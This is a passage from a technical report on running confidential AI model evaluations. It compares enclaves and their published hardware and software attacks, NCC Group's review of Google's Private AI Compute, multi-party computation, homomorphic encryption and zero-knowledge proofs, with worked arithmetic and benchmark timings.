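| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software | Yes | Yes |
| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Machine; $159 | Yes, on TDX in default mode | Yes, on TDX |
| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software, BIOS and a device | Yes | Yes |
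| Skyfall | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software | Yes | No |

When an attacker can only read memory, the score is still correct, but the attacker may steal the test or the weights. The weights' large size doesn't protect them here as it does against smuggling them out in a model's answers. The host usually stores the encrypted file already, so a stolen key of a few dozen bytes is enough to decrypt all 16 gigabytes. The questions in the standard job are small enough to copy directly.

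A false attestation report defeats both secrecy and correctness. Suppose the developer hosts the test and has a stolen attestation key. It can run ordinary software while presenting a signed report that shows the approved enclave. The evaluator checks the signature, finds the expected measurement and sends its questions, which the developer can read. The developer can then sign a score of 0.95 for a model that would have scored 0.731, or for one it never ran. The commitments made before the test don't prevent this, because they are public and the developer can copy them into the report. An evaluator that hosts the test could use a false report to obtain the model's weights.

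If the evaluator receives the answers and grades them itself, the developer can't invent the score. But the developer could still submit answers written by a stronger model or by people who have read the questions.

StackWarp shows that a genuine report can also mislead, because the host can take control of the virtual machine after the chip has measured its software.

A leaked test also does longer-lasting damage than a false score. An honest rerun on another machine can expose the false score, but the leaked test can't be made secret again, and the evaluator may never learn that it leaked.

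### When a party to the test owns the machine

An ordinary cloud customer has good reasons not to worry much about interposers. *Physical integrity* says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. It also quotes a former Google engineer, Dionna Glaze, who argued that no cloud company would steal from its customers because one whistleblower could destroy the business. On this view, enclaves are mainly meant to make it impractical to force a company to hand over its customers' data.

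Those safeguards are much weaker in a confidential test, because a host with a stake in the score may attack its own machine. In the 2026 pilot, Google owned both the cloud and the model. The guards who keep strangers away from a server work for the host, the company that the evaluator needs protection from. The double-blind procedure gives the host no special power except to switch the enclave off, as long as the host does not tamper with the hardware. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain services. These services rely on enclaves so that users need not trust whoever runs the machine, but the manufacturers assume that the operator is trustworthy. Flashbots, which develops one of these services, replied that TEE.fail had attacked a laboratory copy and not its production system, which works under a different security model.

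A large company would still need several employees to carry out the fraud and keep quiet about it. For an ordinary benchmark, a few points are probably not worth the risk. The temptation is greater if a test result could block a product's release, or if the evaluator is a foreign government whose questions would interest an intelligence service. De Meulemeester and colleagues say the ways an interposer could get into a data centre include dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by law enforcement. *Physical integrity* adds that a US national security letter, which demands records and bars the recipient from disclosing the demand, could force a cloud company to cooperate without the customer finding out. The government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023.

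The developer faces the same problem when someone else hosts its weights. For the models whose theft would be most dangerous, RAND also recommends, in a report that Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite, enclaves that are protected against physical attack. AMD expressly excludes this protection from SEV-SNP, as Intel does from its equivalent. An enclave for these models therefore needs to be in a secure building and run by an operator that both sides trust.

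### What each defence leaves open

The most effective defence against a dishonest developer or evaluator is to keep the machine with a neutral host, such as a national laboratory or a cloud company with no stake in the model, where neither side's staff can touch it. This is also better than giving the neutral party the files directly, because the host would have to attack its own hardware to see them. But the host must resist bribery, intruders and its own government, and the equipment needed for a successful attack costs very little.

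A distant evaluator also needs evidence of where the machine is. An ordinary TDX report shows that the chip is genuine but not where it is. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking the location, or accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. Google's Confidential Space, the system used in the pilot, issues tokens signed by Google that can serve as evidence of location. Intel has proposed a more general method, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which whoever operates a server signs a statement tied to the identity of its processor. Participation is voluntary, and Intel had not released the tools when *Physical integrity* appeared. Proof of location would stop a forger working outside a secure building, but not the company that owns the building, and tokens signed by Google are poor evidence if Google is the suspected forger.

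The parties can also refuse reports from machines with outdated firmware. This helps against the software attacks once a fix exists, but the fix can arrive after the attack is public. AMD had firmware for Mior in August 2026 but planned to send server makers the complete platform update only in December, a month after the attack was published. A test in November would have had to rely on the host's honesty or use other hardware. Firmware rules don't stop physical attacks. TEE.fail worked on a fully updated machine, and a forger with the stolen key can write any version number into a report.

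Revocation means that the manufacturer or the verifier stops accepting a compromised chip's key. It works only if somebody discovers that the key was stolen, and a host that stole it from its own machine won't report the theft. Under Intel's proposed scheme, resetting a processor would give it a new identity and invalidate old endorsements, which would limit how long a stolen key stays useful. Earlier scores would remain in doubt because nobody would know which reports came from the thief. The register of runs should therefore record which chip's key signed each score, so that the parties can repeat the affected tests.

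Repeating the test on enclaves from different manufacturers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggested, protects the score at the expense of the secrets. If an attacker has a probability p of breaking each of two enclaves, and the two are independent, then

$$P(\text{forged score}) = p^2, \qquad P(\text{leak}) = 1 - (1-p)^2$$

With p at 5 per cent, the chance of a forged score falls to 0.25 per cent, while the chance of a leak rises to 9.75 per cent. This calculation overstates the protection against forgery, because TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD, and a single dishonest host could attack both machines. The enclaves would need different hosts as well as different chips. To limit the leak, the evaluator could send only 100 of its 1,000 questions to the second enclave. The average over 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so this check would catch a made-up score of 95 per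 cent but could miss a score inflated by five points. The weights would still have to go into both enclaves.

Better hardware would solve more of the problem, but it won't be available soon. Chuang and colleagues say manufacturers need non-deterministic memory encryption that works for large amounts of memory, and call for further research on it. AMD has announced chips with a built-in sensor layer that detects tampering and blocks start-up. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, these are specialised adaptive chips, not server processors, and samples are not due until the second half of 2027.

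### NCC Group's review of Private AI Compute

Most people who read a score cannot check any of this, so they depend on specialists. One of the more detailed public examples of their work concerns Google's Private AI Compute, which processes data from phones on Google's servers and is meant to keep that data from Google's staff. Although it is not a testing system, its users also have to trust a company that owns the model, the cloud and, in this case, the AI chips.

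Google hired the security firm NCC Group, which published its assessment as *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025). Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work between spring and autumn. They spent 21 of those days on the overall architecture, 20 on the encryption and attestation between components, 44 on selected parts such as the front-end server's source code and the log of approved software, and 15 on the public summary.

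The scope excluded the phone apps and the confidential computing platform based on AMD SEV-SNP. The reviewers therefore assumed the security of the layer that Fabricked and Mior broke a year later. Such exclusions are normal, but a reader who sees only that experts have reviewed the system could easily miss this one.

The problems NCC Group found included a timing leak in the relay that hides users' network addresses. The leak could identify a user under certain conditions, but NCC Group judged it hard to exploit, and Google replied that the traffic of many simultaneous users obscures the signal. Other flaws could have let an attacker block the service, and one weakness in the connection protocol had uncertain consequences. Google said it was working on the findings. It already publishes hashes of the server software, and it promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence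 later.

The main limit is in the design, which relies on a central Google system called Borg Prime to check the attestation reports and issue the tokens that other components accept. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the system protects users well against a rogue administrator, but that data could still get out if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google could, for instance, have Borg Prime approve a modified server that copies everything. Protection against individual employees is valuable to a phone user, but an evaluator testing Google's model would need protection against Google itself.

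NCC Group thinks this limit is unavoidable for now, because whoever builds the hardware can always add a way to extract the data it processes. It says that computing on encrypted data or splitting the work among independent companies could avoid the problem in principle. It considers both impractical for modern AI, which it estimates needs millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these techniques can handle.

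## Computing the score on encrypted or split data

Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption protect the weights and the questions with mathematics, so neither party has to trust a chip manufacturer or the owner of a machine. NCC Group considered both methods impractical for modern AI. They are still impractical for large models that write long answers, but speeds published since 2024 suggest that a multiple-choice test of a model with 8 billion weights would take less than a day on fast hardware, provided that the participants follow the protocol.

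### Adding and multiplying split numbers

Suppose the developer has a secret weight w = 7 and the evaluator has a secret input x = 5. They count on a dial with 100 positions, so that 99 + 1 is 0. The developer picks the random number 45, sends it to the evaluator and keeps 62, because 62 + 45 = 107, which is 7 on the dial. The evaluator learns nothing about w from 45, since every weight is equally likely to produce it. In the same way, the evaluator splits 5 into 91 for the developer and 14 for itself. These pieces are called shares.

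Each party can add its own shares without talking to the other. The developer gets 62 + 91 = 53 on the dial, and the evaluator gets 45 + 14 = 59. These add up to 112, which is 12 on the dial, the same as 7 + 5.

Multiplication is harder because the product (62 + 45)(91 + 14) contains terms such as 62 × 14, whose factors belong to different parties. The usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses three extra numbers, a, b and c = ab, that somebody prepares and splits in advance.

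| | Developer's share | Evaluator's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| x | 91 | 14 | 5 |
| a | 81 | 49 | 30 |
| b | 68 | 34 | 2 |
| c = ab | 33 | 27 | 60 |

The parties subtract their shares and reveal only the differences d = w − a = 77 and e = x − b = 3. These give nothing away, because the evaluator doesn't know a and the developer doesn't know b. The product follows from

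$$wx = (a+d)(b+e) = c + d\,b + e\,a + d\,e$$

The developer computes 33 + 77 × 68 + 3 × 81 + 77 × 3 = 5,743, or 43 on the dial. The evaluator leaves out the last term and computes 27 + 77 × 34 + 3 × 49 = 2,792, or 92 on the dial. The two results add up to 135, or 35 on the dial, which is 7 × 5.

The parties can use each triple only once. If they used the same a for two weights, anyone who saw the revealed differences could subtract one from the other and learn how far apart the weights are. Running a language model therefore uses up an enormous quantity of prepared random numbers.

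Real systems use a much larger dial and write fractions as whole numbers, for example 1.50 as 150. Multiplying 1.50 by 0.25 then gives 150 × 25 = 3,750, which stands for 0.3750 and has four decimal places instead of two. The parties need a further protocol to drop the last two digits, because neither of them can see the number.

### Calculating on encrypted numbers

In homomorphic encryption, the evaluator encrypts its questions and the developer does all the calculation. A toy scheme shows the principle. The evaluator chooses the secret key 10,007. To encrypt 5, it multiplies by 100, adds a small random error of 3 and then adds a random multiple of the key:

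$$500 + 3 + 8 \times 10{,}007 = 80{,}559$$

The evaluator encrypts 2 as 200 + 2 + 5 × 10,007 = 50,237 and sends both encrypted numbers to the developer, whose secret weights are 3 and 4. The developer computes 3 × 80,559 + 4 × 50,237 = 442,625 and returns the result. The evaluator divides by 10,007, gets a remainder of 2,317 and rounds it to 23 hundreds. The decrypted score is therefore 23, which matches the unencrypted calculation, 3 × 5 + 4 × 2.

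This toy scheme is easy to break, and real schemes use polynomials with thousands of coefficients, but their error also grows with each operation. In the example, the error has grown from 3 and 2 to 17, and once it passes 50, rounding gives a wrong answer. Before that happens, the developer has to refresh the encrypted number with a slow procedure called bootstrapping, which in effect decrypts the number inside another layer of encryption.

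Homomorphic encryption suits an evaluator with a secret grading method, because the evaluator alone decrypts the answers and can grade them on its own machine.

### Why softmax and long answers are expensive

Most of a language model's computation is matrix products, which are large collections of weighted sums like the one above. Both methods handle these fairly well. One triple of random matrices is enough to compute a whole matrix product on shares. CKKS, a common homomorphic scheme, can pack tens of thousands of numbers into one encrypted object and process them all at once.

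The difficulty comes from the steps between the matrix products. Softmax turns a list of scores z into weights that add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This needs exponentials and a division. Activation functions, which the model applies to individual numbers, often require comparing a number with zero. None of these operations is a simple sum or product. Even comparing numbers is hard when they are split into shares, because neither 62 nor 45 shows whether the hidden number is large or small.

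*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses function secret sharing. To apply a function to a secret value x, the parties reveal x + r, where r is a random mask, and use keys prepared for that mask to obtain shares of the result. The keys give them, in split form, the interval containing x and the simple polynomial that approximates the function there. Ma and colleagues tested this on BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. Softmax, activation functions and similar steps took 56 per cent of the computing time in Sigma, the earlier system they built on, and 42 per cent in FuseFSS.

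Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ROSETTA*, measured the same problem under homomorphic encryption. A model repeats the softmax in every layer. For a softmax over 1,024 scores, the exponentials and the division took 44.1 seconds with CKKS and 57.9 seconds with TFHE, a scheme that encrypts one number at a time but can look up any function in a table. *ROSETTA* cut the time to 22.2 seconds by using CKKS for the 1,024 exponentials and TFHE for the single division.

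The refreshing step also takes less time if designers place it well. *ENSI* (2025) merged it with another operation in a 700-million-weight model, reducing it to 1 per cent of the running time, compared with 62.3 per cent in an earlier system.

Long answers are slow to generate because each new token needs its own pass through the model. A single token leaves most of the space in a packed ciphertext unused, whereas the hundreds of tokens in a question fill it. In multi-party computation, the parties also need new keys and new rounds of messages for every token.

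### Who computes and who must not collude

The developer and the evaluator can run a multi-party computation by themselves. Each holds one share of everything, and neither has a reason to help the other steal its own secret, so collusion is not a concern. This arrangement is slow. Ma and colleagues ran two such systems, BOLT and BumbleBee, on a BERT model with 128 tokens of text, and each took about five minutes. BOLT exchanged 58 gigabytes of data. Their own system took 1.15 seconds and exchanged 0.9 gigabytes for BERT-base, but the times aren't comparable because BOLT and BumbleBee ran without GPUs.

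Much of the faster system's speed comes from having a dealer prepare the triples and keys in advance. For BERT-base, these took up 13.7 gigabytes. The dealer never sees the model's weights or the test questions, but it knows every mask. If it told the developer the mask r, the developer could subtract r from the revealed x + r and read the evaluator's data. The evaluator and the developer therefore each have to trust that the dealer won't collude with the other.

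Three parties can also share the computation. In the usual design, no single party learns anything, but any two can reconstruct the secrets by combining their shares. The developer and the evaluator could leave the work to outside companies and send each of them only shares. Secrecy would then depend on those companies staying independent, which is doubtful if one government can give orders to all of them.

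### Parties that cheat

A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives. A malicious party may also send false messages, which a developer could use to inflate its test score. Suppose the parties hold shares of 731, the number of correct answers. If the developer adds 50 to its share before they combine them, the score rises from 73.1 to 78.1 per cent, and a protocol designed only for semi-honest parties cannot detect the change.

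In protocols that protect against malicious parties, the parties also hold shares of a check value αx for each secret number x, where α is a random number that neither of them knows. To add 50 to x undetected, a developer would have to add 50α to the check value, but it can only guess α. The check values roughly double the data that the parties process, and the total overhead is often greater. Ma and colleagues mention SHARK, a 2025 system that provides this kind of security for AI models, but they assume semi-honest parties in their own system, as do Yu and colleagues.

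Neither kind of protocol prevents the developer from entering a different model, because the weights are the developer's input and the protocol computes correctly with whatever it receives. The evaluator could likewise enter easier questions than the ones it committed to.

The commitments made before the test help only if the computation checks the inputs against them. The parties could hash the shared weights inside the protocol and compare the result with c_M. But SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time, so a 16-gigabyte file needs 250 million steps, each with many single-bit operations that are slow to compute on shares. Another approach is to add a zero-knowledge proof that the input matches the commitment. pvCNN, a scheme for testing image classifiers, combines homomorphic encryption with proofs.

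These methods also reveal more about the model than an enclave has to. Both parties need the architecture to know which operations to carry out, so a developer would have to disclose the number and size of the model's layers even if it treats them as a trade secret.

### Encrypted tests of X-ray models

Hospitals and makers of diagnostic software face the same conflict as evaluators and AI developers, with patient records in place of test questions. In *Secure Medical Image Analysis with CrypTFlow*, Alvarez-Valle, Bhatu and colleagues (2020) built a system that automatically converts ordinary AI code into a multi-party protocol. They used it to run a model that detects lung disease in chest X-rays and another that outlines organs and tumours in CT scans for radiotherapy. Their improved protocol needed three semi-honest parties.

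Soin, Bhatu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, did without the third party because they thought it would add legal work. They tested a chest X-ray model with 7 million weights on 1,149 images from seven sites in the United States and India. One ordinary four-core cloud machine held the weights and another held the images, and the link between them carried 3 gigabits per second.

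Each image took 15 minutes, compared with 0.3 seconds without protection, and required 60 gigabytes of traffic. Processing all 1,149 images one after another would take 12 days and 69 terabytes of traffic, although the team points out that many machines could share the work. Sending 60 gigabytes over that link would take less than three minutes, so the network was not the main obstacle.

The encryption had almost no effect on accuracy. Soin and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with a disease higher than one without it. The average AUROC was 0.89 on one set of images and 0.90 on the other, both with and without encryption. For any single diagnosis, encryption changed the AUROC by at most 0.02, well within the margin of error.

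Soin and colleagues argue that spending 15 minutes per image is worthwhile if it replaces weeks or months of legal negotiation. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the two, and a hospital would probably still want a contract.

### TRUCE

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models. It is an open-source platform, built at Microsoft Research India, where model owners and test owners can agree to a test and publish the result on a leaderboard. The test can run in five ways: through the developer's interface, on the evaluator's own machine if the model is openly published, through a trusted third party, in an enclave, or by multi-party computation if the parties trust nobody with the unencrypted data.

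For multi-party computation, the developer and the evaluator each ran Sigma on a machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The two machines were connected at 24 gigabits per second.

| Model | Test | Trusted third party | Enclave | Multi-party computation | Traffic per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | SST2 (sentiment) | 1.4 ms | 1.6 ms | 1.3 s | 0.8 GB |
| Airavata | IndicXNLI (inference in Indian languages) | 8.3 ms | 8.5 ms | 12.2 s | 15 GB |
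| Llama2-7B | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 53 ms | 54 ms | 12.3 s | 39 GB |
| VGG16 | ImageNet (photographs) | 0.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 0.3 s | 0.3 GB |

Multi-party computation slowed Llama2-7B by a factor of about 230. Processing the 5,153 LAMBADA passages at 12.3 seconds each would take 17.6 hours and generate nearly 200 terabytes of traffic. Rajore and colleagues call this overhead tractable, which is fair if the two machines are in the same data centre. The baseline times for the language models are averages over ten samples of 100 tokens rather than complete test sets.

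The published times also exclude preparing the keys that Sigma needs in advance. Rajore and colleagues report neither how long this takes nor how much storage the keys need. When Ma and colleagues ran Sigma on LLaMA-7B, the keys for a single 64-token text filled 146 gigabytes.

Rajore and colleagues acknowledge that the most efficient protocols assume semi-honest parties. They also discuss an evaluator that shows an auditor good questions and then uses bad ones in the test. As a remedy, they propose that the evaluator commit to the questions and give a zero-knowledge proof that it entered those same questions. With an enclave, this proof is unnecessary because the enclave can check the commitment itself.

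### Current speeds for language models

PUMA, published in 2023, is the usual starting point for private language models. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security methods for AI services, describes it as the first system of its kind to run a model with 7 billion weights. It took about five minutes per token with three semi-honest parties. According to the review, most later work is still limited to models the size of BERT.

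A few recent systems have gone further. In one, Ma and colleagues ran LLaMA-3.1-8B, which is the same size as the model in the standard job, with one RTX PRO 6000 GPU for each party. The system took 6.6 seconds to prepare 160 gigabytes of keys, then 10.6 seconds to process a 64-token text.

Yu and colleagues report 5.2 minutes per token for LLaMA-3-8B under homomorphic encryption on an A100 GPU, and 2.3 hours per token without a GPU. The method is no faster than PUMA, but it needs no third party and very little network traffic. The figure is an estimate from separately timed parts and excludes the time to process the question.

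*Cachemir* (2026) claims less than 100 seconds per token for the same model on a GPU. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt that system in their own software, it took 8.2 minutes. Both numbers come from teams with an interest in their own system looking faster.

| Source | Method | Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Three parties | LLaMA-7B | Three parties' machines | about 300 s per token |
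| Rajore and colleagues | Two parties, prepared keys | Llama2-7B | Two H100s, 24 Gbit/s | 12.3 s per 100-token text |
| Ma and colleagues | Two parties and a dealer | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Two RTX PRO 6000s, fast link | 10.6 s per 64-token text, plus 6.6 s for keys |
| *Cachemir* | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | GPU | under 100 s per token |
| Yu and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | LLaMA-3-8B | One A100 | 311 s per token, without reading |

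The fast times from Ma and colleagues need two qualifications. Their system treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise, and hiding them takes extra work. In the BERT-base test, the parties' GPUs also exchanged data at roughly 7 gigabytes per second, much faster than two organisations in different cities are likely to manage. The team calculated that BERT-base would take 3.4 seconds instead of 1.15 on a local network with 1 gigabyte per second, and 9.9 seconds on a long-distance link with 400 megabytes per second.

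### The cost of the standard job

Ma and colleagues timed LLaMA-3.1-8B on texts of 16, 32 and 64 tokens. The three times lie on a straight line:

$$T(n) \approx 4.7 + 0.092\,n \ \text{seconds}$$

For a 300-token question, this gives about 32 seconds. The one-token version of the standard job would therefore take about 9 hours, plus 5 hours to prepare the keys. The timings from Rajore and colleagues, who kept the weights secret, give an estimate of about 10 hours. Both estimates are probably a little low, because some of a language model's computation grows faster than text length.

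Data volumes are a bigger problem. By the same extrapolation, the keys for 1,000 questions would fill about 540 terabytes. Sending them over a 24-gigabit link would take the dealer about 50 hours, so the dealer is better placed next to the parties' machines. At the traffic Rajore and colleagues measured, the parties would also exchange about 116 terabytes with each other. On an ordinary 1-gigabit connection, that exchange alone would take between five and eleven days, depending on whether the figure includes both directions.

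Written answers take much longer. After reading the question, the model must make another 199 passes for each answer. Every pass has the fixed overhead of 4.7 seconds, even though it produces just one token. Answering the questions one at a time would take about 11 days, plus 8 or 9 days to prepare some 12 petabytes of keys.

| | One-token answers | 200-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties and a dealer | 9 hours, plus 5 for keys | 11 days, plus 8 or 9 for keys |
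| Homomorphic encryption, one A100 | at least 86 hours | about 2 years |

The homomorphic estimates use the speed from Yu and colleagues. The lower limit for one-token answers assumes that reading a 300-token question takes at least as long as writing one token. Two years on one GPU is about 17,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. An evaluator could shorten the wait by renting 100 GPUs, since the questions are independent. An enclave would do the same job in less than two minutes for about 30 cents.

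The parties could narrow the gap in multi-party computation by generating the next token of many answers in the same pass, so that the answers share the fixed overhead. If this worked perfectly for all 1,000 questions, generating the answers would take about 5 hours instead of 11 days. Ma and colleagues processed one text at a time, so no measurement supports this estimate. Each pass would also need well over a terabyte of keys.

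Multiple-choice questions also require fewer comparisons. LLaMA-3.1 has to compare scores for about 128,000 possible tokens to choose the next one freely, but choosing between A, B, C and D takes only four scores and three comparisons. The parties can then compare the choice with the reference answer and count the correct answers while everything is still in shares, so they reveal only the total.

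### What the approximations do to accuracy

Because of rounding and approximate functions, the parties run a slightly different model from the one the developer sells. In the best systems the difference is small. Ma and colleagues compared their arithmetic with ordinary software on 13 combinations of model and task, and accuracy changed by between −0.25 and +0.59 percentage points, less than the standard job's chance error of 1.4 points. But they tested BERT and GPT-type models, all much smaller than LLaMA-3.1-8B.

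Yu and colleagues tested four larger models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and measured perplexity, which rises when a model becomes worse at predicting text. Their approximations raised it by 1.4 per cent on average and 4.3 per cent at worst. An older method, PEGASUS, was about as fast for some operations but raised perplexity by 116 per cent on average, which the team says makes the output incoherent. They ran these tests on unencrypted data, using the approximate functions in place of the exact ones, and didn't measure how many test answers changed.

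An approximation also works only within a range its designers choose in advance. In LLaMA-3-8B, the scores entering softmax spanned less than 64 in 31 of the 32 layers, but up to 109 in the last. Two earlier methods failed completely on this model because their fixed ranges were too narrow. An unusual question could also push a value out of range, and the developer would not notice because it can't see the values.

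Some systems go further and replace softmax or the activation functions with simpler ones, then retrain the model to compensate. The score then measures the retrained model, not the original. The developer and the evaluator should settle the approximations along with the other settings before the test. They can also run the ordinary and the approximate model on a public test and publish both scores, which would show how much of any shortfall comes from the method.

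## Proving a score with zero-knowledge proofs

A multi-party computation normally gives only its participants reason to trust the result. A zero-knowledge proof can be a file that anyone can check later, so it suits a score that regulators and customers need to trust. The developer runs the model on its own machines and produces the proof along with the answers.

Before the test, the developer publishes a commitment c_M to its weights. Afterwards it claims to know weights W and a salt r for which

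$$H(r \,\|\, W) = c_M \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big(x_i, M_W(x_i)\big) = s$$

M_W is the model with weights W, g is the grading rule and s is the published score. Whoever checks the proof learns that both equations hold and nothing else about W or r. If the questions x_i must stay secret, the claim can refer to the root of the evaluator's hash tree instead. SHA-256 is slow inside a proof, as it is on secret shares, so practical systems use commitments designed for their own arithmetic.

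The claim also has to specify how the model chooses each token. If the choice is random, a developer could generate 20 answers to each question, all genuine outputs of the committed model, and submit the best. The parties can prevent this by requiring the most probable token at every step or by fixing the random numbers in advance.

### Turning a model into arithmetic

Like multi-party computation, proof systems check additions and multiplications of whole numbers that wrap around like positions on a dial, here with a huge prime number of positions. Fractions are again multiplied by a scale factor to make them whole numbers. With a scale factor of 1,000, 1.503 × 0.25 becomes 1,503 × 250 = 375,750. Because both inputs were scaled, the developer has to divide the result by 1,000 to return to the original scale.

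The dial has no ordinary division with rounding. The developer therefore supplies the quotient b and a remainder ρ, and the proof shows that

$$a = c\,b + \rho, \qquad 0 \le \rho < c$$

In the example, 375,750 = 1,000 × 375 + 750. Without the limit on the remainder, a dishonest developer could write 375,750 = 1,000 × 0 + 375,750 and claim that the result is 0. A single missing condition of this kind would let false proofs pass, so somebody has to review the software that translates the model into conditions.

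This method always rounds down, and the errors add up over many layers. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) rounds to the nearest whole number by proving 2a + c = 2cb + ρ with ρ below 2c. The example becomes 752,500 = 2,000 × 376 + 500, so the result is 376. This raised the accuracy of three image classifiers by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points compared with rounding down.

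Most of a model's work consists of matrix products, which the checker can verify without repeating them. Suppose the developer claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\2&6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}12&8\\23&27\end{pmatrix}$$

The checker picks two random numbers, say 10 and 7, multiplies the first column of the claimed product by 10 and the second by 7, and adds the results to get 12 × 10 + 8 × 7 = 176 and 23 × 10 + 27 × 7 = 419. Doing the same with the second matrix gives 57 and 62, and multiplying the first matrix by these gives 176 and 419 again. If the developer had written 28 instead of 27, the claimed product would have given 426 instead of 419, and the check would have failed. The checker picks from so many possible numbers that a false product has almost no chance of passing. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product takes about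 69 billion multiplications, while checking it takes about 50 million.

In this simple form, the checker would have to see the weights. Recent systems for language models use the sum-check protocol, which reduces the claim about a whole product to a claim about one random combination of the weights. The developer can prove that this combination matches its commitment without disclosing the weights.

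Exponentials and other non-linear steps need lookup tables. The two sides agree in advance on a table of inputs and outputs, and the proof shows that every input-output pair the model used is in the table. Greater precision requires a longer table. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues raised the scale factor from 2¹² to 2¹⁵, the time to prove one training step on one image rose from 47.5 to 328 seconds.

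Softmax divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, and careless rounding can make the result wrong. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give the example of two scores whose exponentials are ½ and 1, so softmax should return ⅓ and ⅔. With a scale factor of 1,000, the exponentials become 500 and 1,000, and their sum is 1,500. Dividing directly and rounding gives 0 and 1. Multiplying the exponentials by 1,000 again before dividing gives 333 and 667, which correctly represent ⅓ and ⅔ at that scale.

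### Who proves and who checks

The developer does nearly all the work. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe the procedure for their open-source toolkit, ezkl. The toolkit converts a model from a standard file format into a list of conditions and creates two keys, a large one for proving and a small one for checking. The developer runs the model on the test as usual, then generates a proof for each answer, and can release the answers immediately and the proofs later.

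Generating a proof takes much more time and storage than verifying one. For a tiny language model, the proving key was 219 gigabytes and generating one proof took 46 minutes. Anyone with the 4.2-kilobyte verification key could verify the proof in 2.7 seconds.

South and colleagues offer three ways to present the results. The simplest is to publish all the individual proofs, which exposes the model's answers but lets others look for patterns, such as a face recognition system that does worse on some groups. The developer can also make one larger proof that all the individual proofs are valid, still with the answers attached. The third option adds the grading to the larger proof and discloses only the score. This protects the answers best, but it takes more computation, and somebody has to check the grading code.

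A proof is useful to outsiders only if it is non-interactive. In an interactive system, the checker sends the developer random numbers during the proof, and an outsider who reads the record later cannot tell whether the two agreed on the numbers beforehand. A non-interactive system derives the numbers by hashing the developer's earlier messages. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) and *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) present non-interactive proofs for language models.

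Users of a proof don't have to trust a chip manufacturer or a cloud company, but some proof systems need a one-time set-up, while others don't. The set-up creates public parameters and a secret, and anyone who kept the secret could forge proofs. The set-up that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe had more than 75 contributors, and it is secure if at least one of them destroyed their part of the secret.

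Both teams' proofs reveal the model's architecture, because the conditions follow its layers. South and colleagues think future systems could hide some details, such as the number of layers, but would need larger proofs.

### The developer sees the questions

To make a proof, the prover needs the model's weights, the test question and every intermediate value the model computes. The developer won't share the weights, so it has to be the prover and must receive the questions. A proof alone therefore hides the weights from the evaluator but not the test from the developer.

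South and colleagues discuss private benchmarks, for which the developer publishes only a hash of the test and hides the questions and answers inside the proof. This keeps the test from the public, but the developer still has a readable copy, so the evaluator's problem remains.

The simplest solution is to use the questions once. The developer commits to its weights, code and settings before the evaluator discloses the test. Reading the questions can't improve this score, because the proof shows that every answer came from the weights the developer had already fixed. But the developer can train its next model on them, so the evaluator has to write another 1,000 questions and make sure they are equally difficult. Several developers could share the expense by committing to their models by the same date and taking the same test. Disclosing the questions doesn't work for a test on weapons design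 or another subject where the questions are sensitive.

### Proofs about encrypted questions

*pvCNN* (Weng, Weng et al., 2022) combines zero-knowledge proofs with homomorphic encryption to test image classifiers. The tester encrypts the images, and the developer runs the first layers of its model on them without being able to see them. A separate server receives the output of those layers unencrypted, runs the remaining layers and counts the correct answers. The developer and the server each prove that they did their part correctly, and a further proof links the two.

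Running only part of the model under homomorphic encryption saves a lot of time, since such encryption is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary calculation, according to Weng and colleagues. They tested LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. One encrypted image took 13 seconds when only the first layer ran under encryption and 56 seconds when all the main layers did. Storage rose from 5 megabytes to 2 gigabytes.

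The proofs were also large, at 351 megabytes for a single layer applied to 1,000 images. The paper lists the time to check that proof as about 54,600 seconds, or 15 hours, but the same table appears to mix up units elsewhere, so the figure may be in milliseconds.

The design protects less than a confidential test needs. The server learns the later layers of the model and might be able to reconstruct the images from the half-processed data. Weng and colleagues rely on dividing the model at a suitable layer, or on special training, to prevent reconstruction. It would probably be easier for the developer, who knows the first layers, if the server passed on the data. The correct labels are also public, which would reveal the answer key in a multiple-choice test.

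### Proofs with multi-party computation or an enclave

Multi-party computation with proofs of the committed inputs would hide the questions completely, but protecting it against false messages can be very expensive. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an eight-layer image model under a protocol with this protection could require 5 petabytes of traffic and $450,000 in network charges. Testing takes far less computation than training, but a language model is also far larger than that image model.

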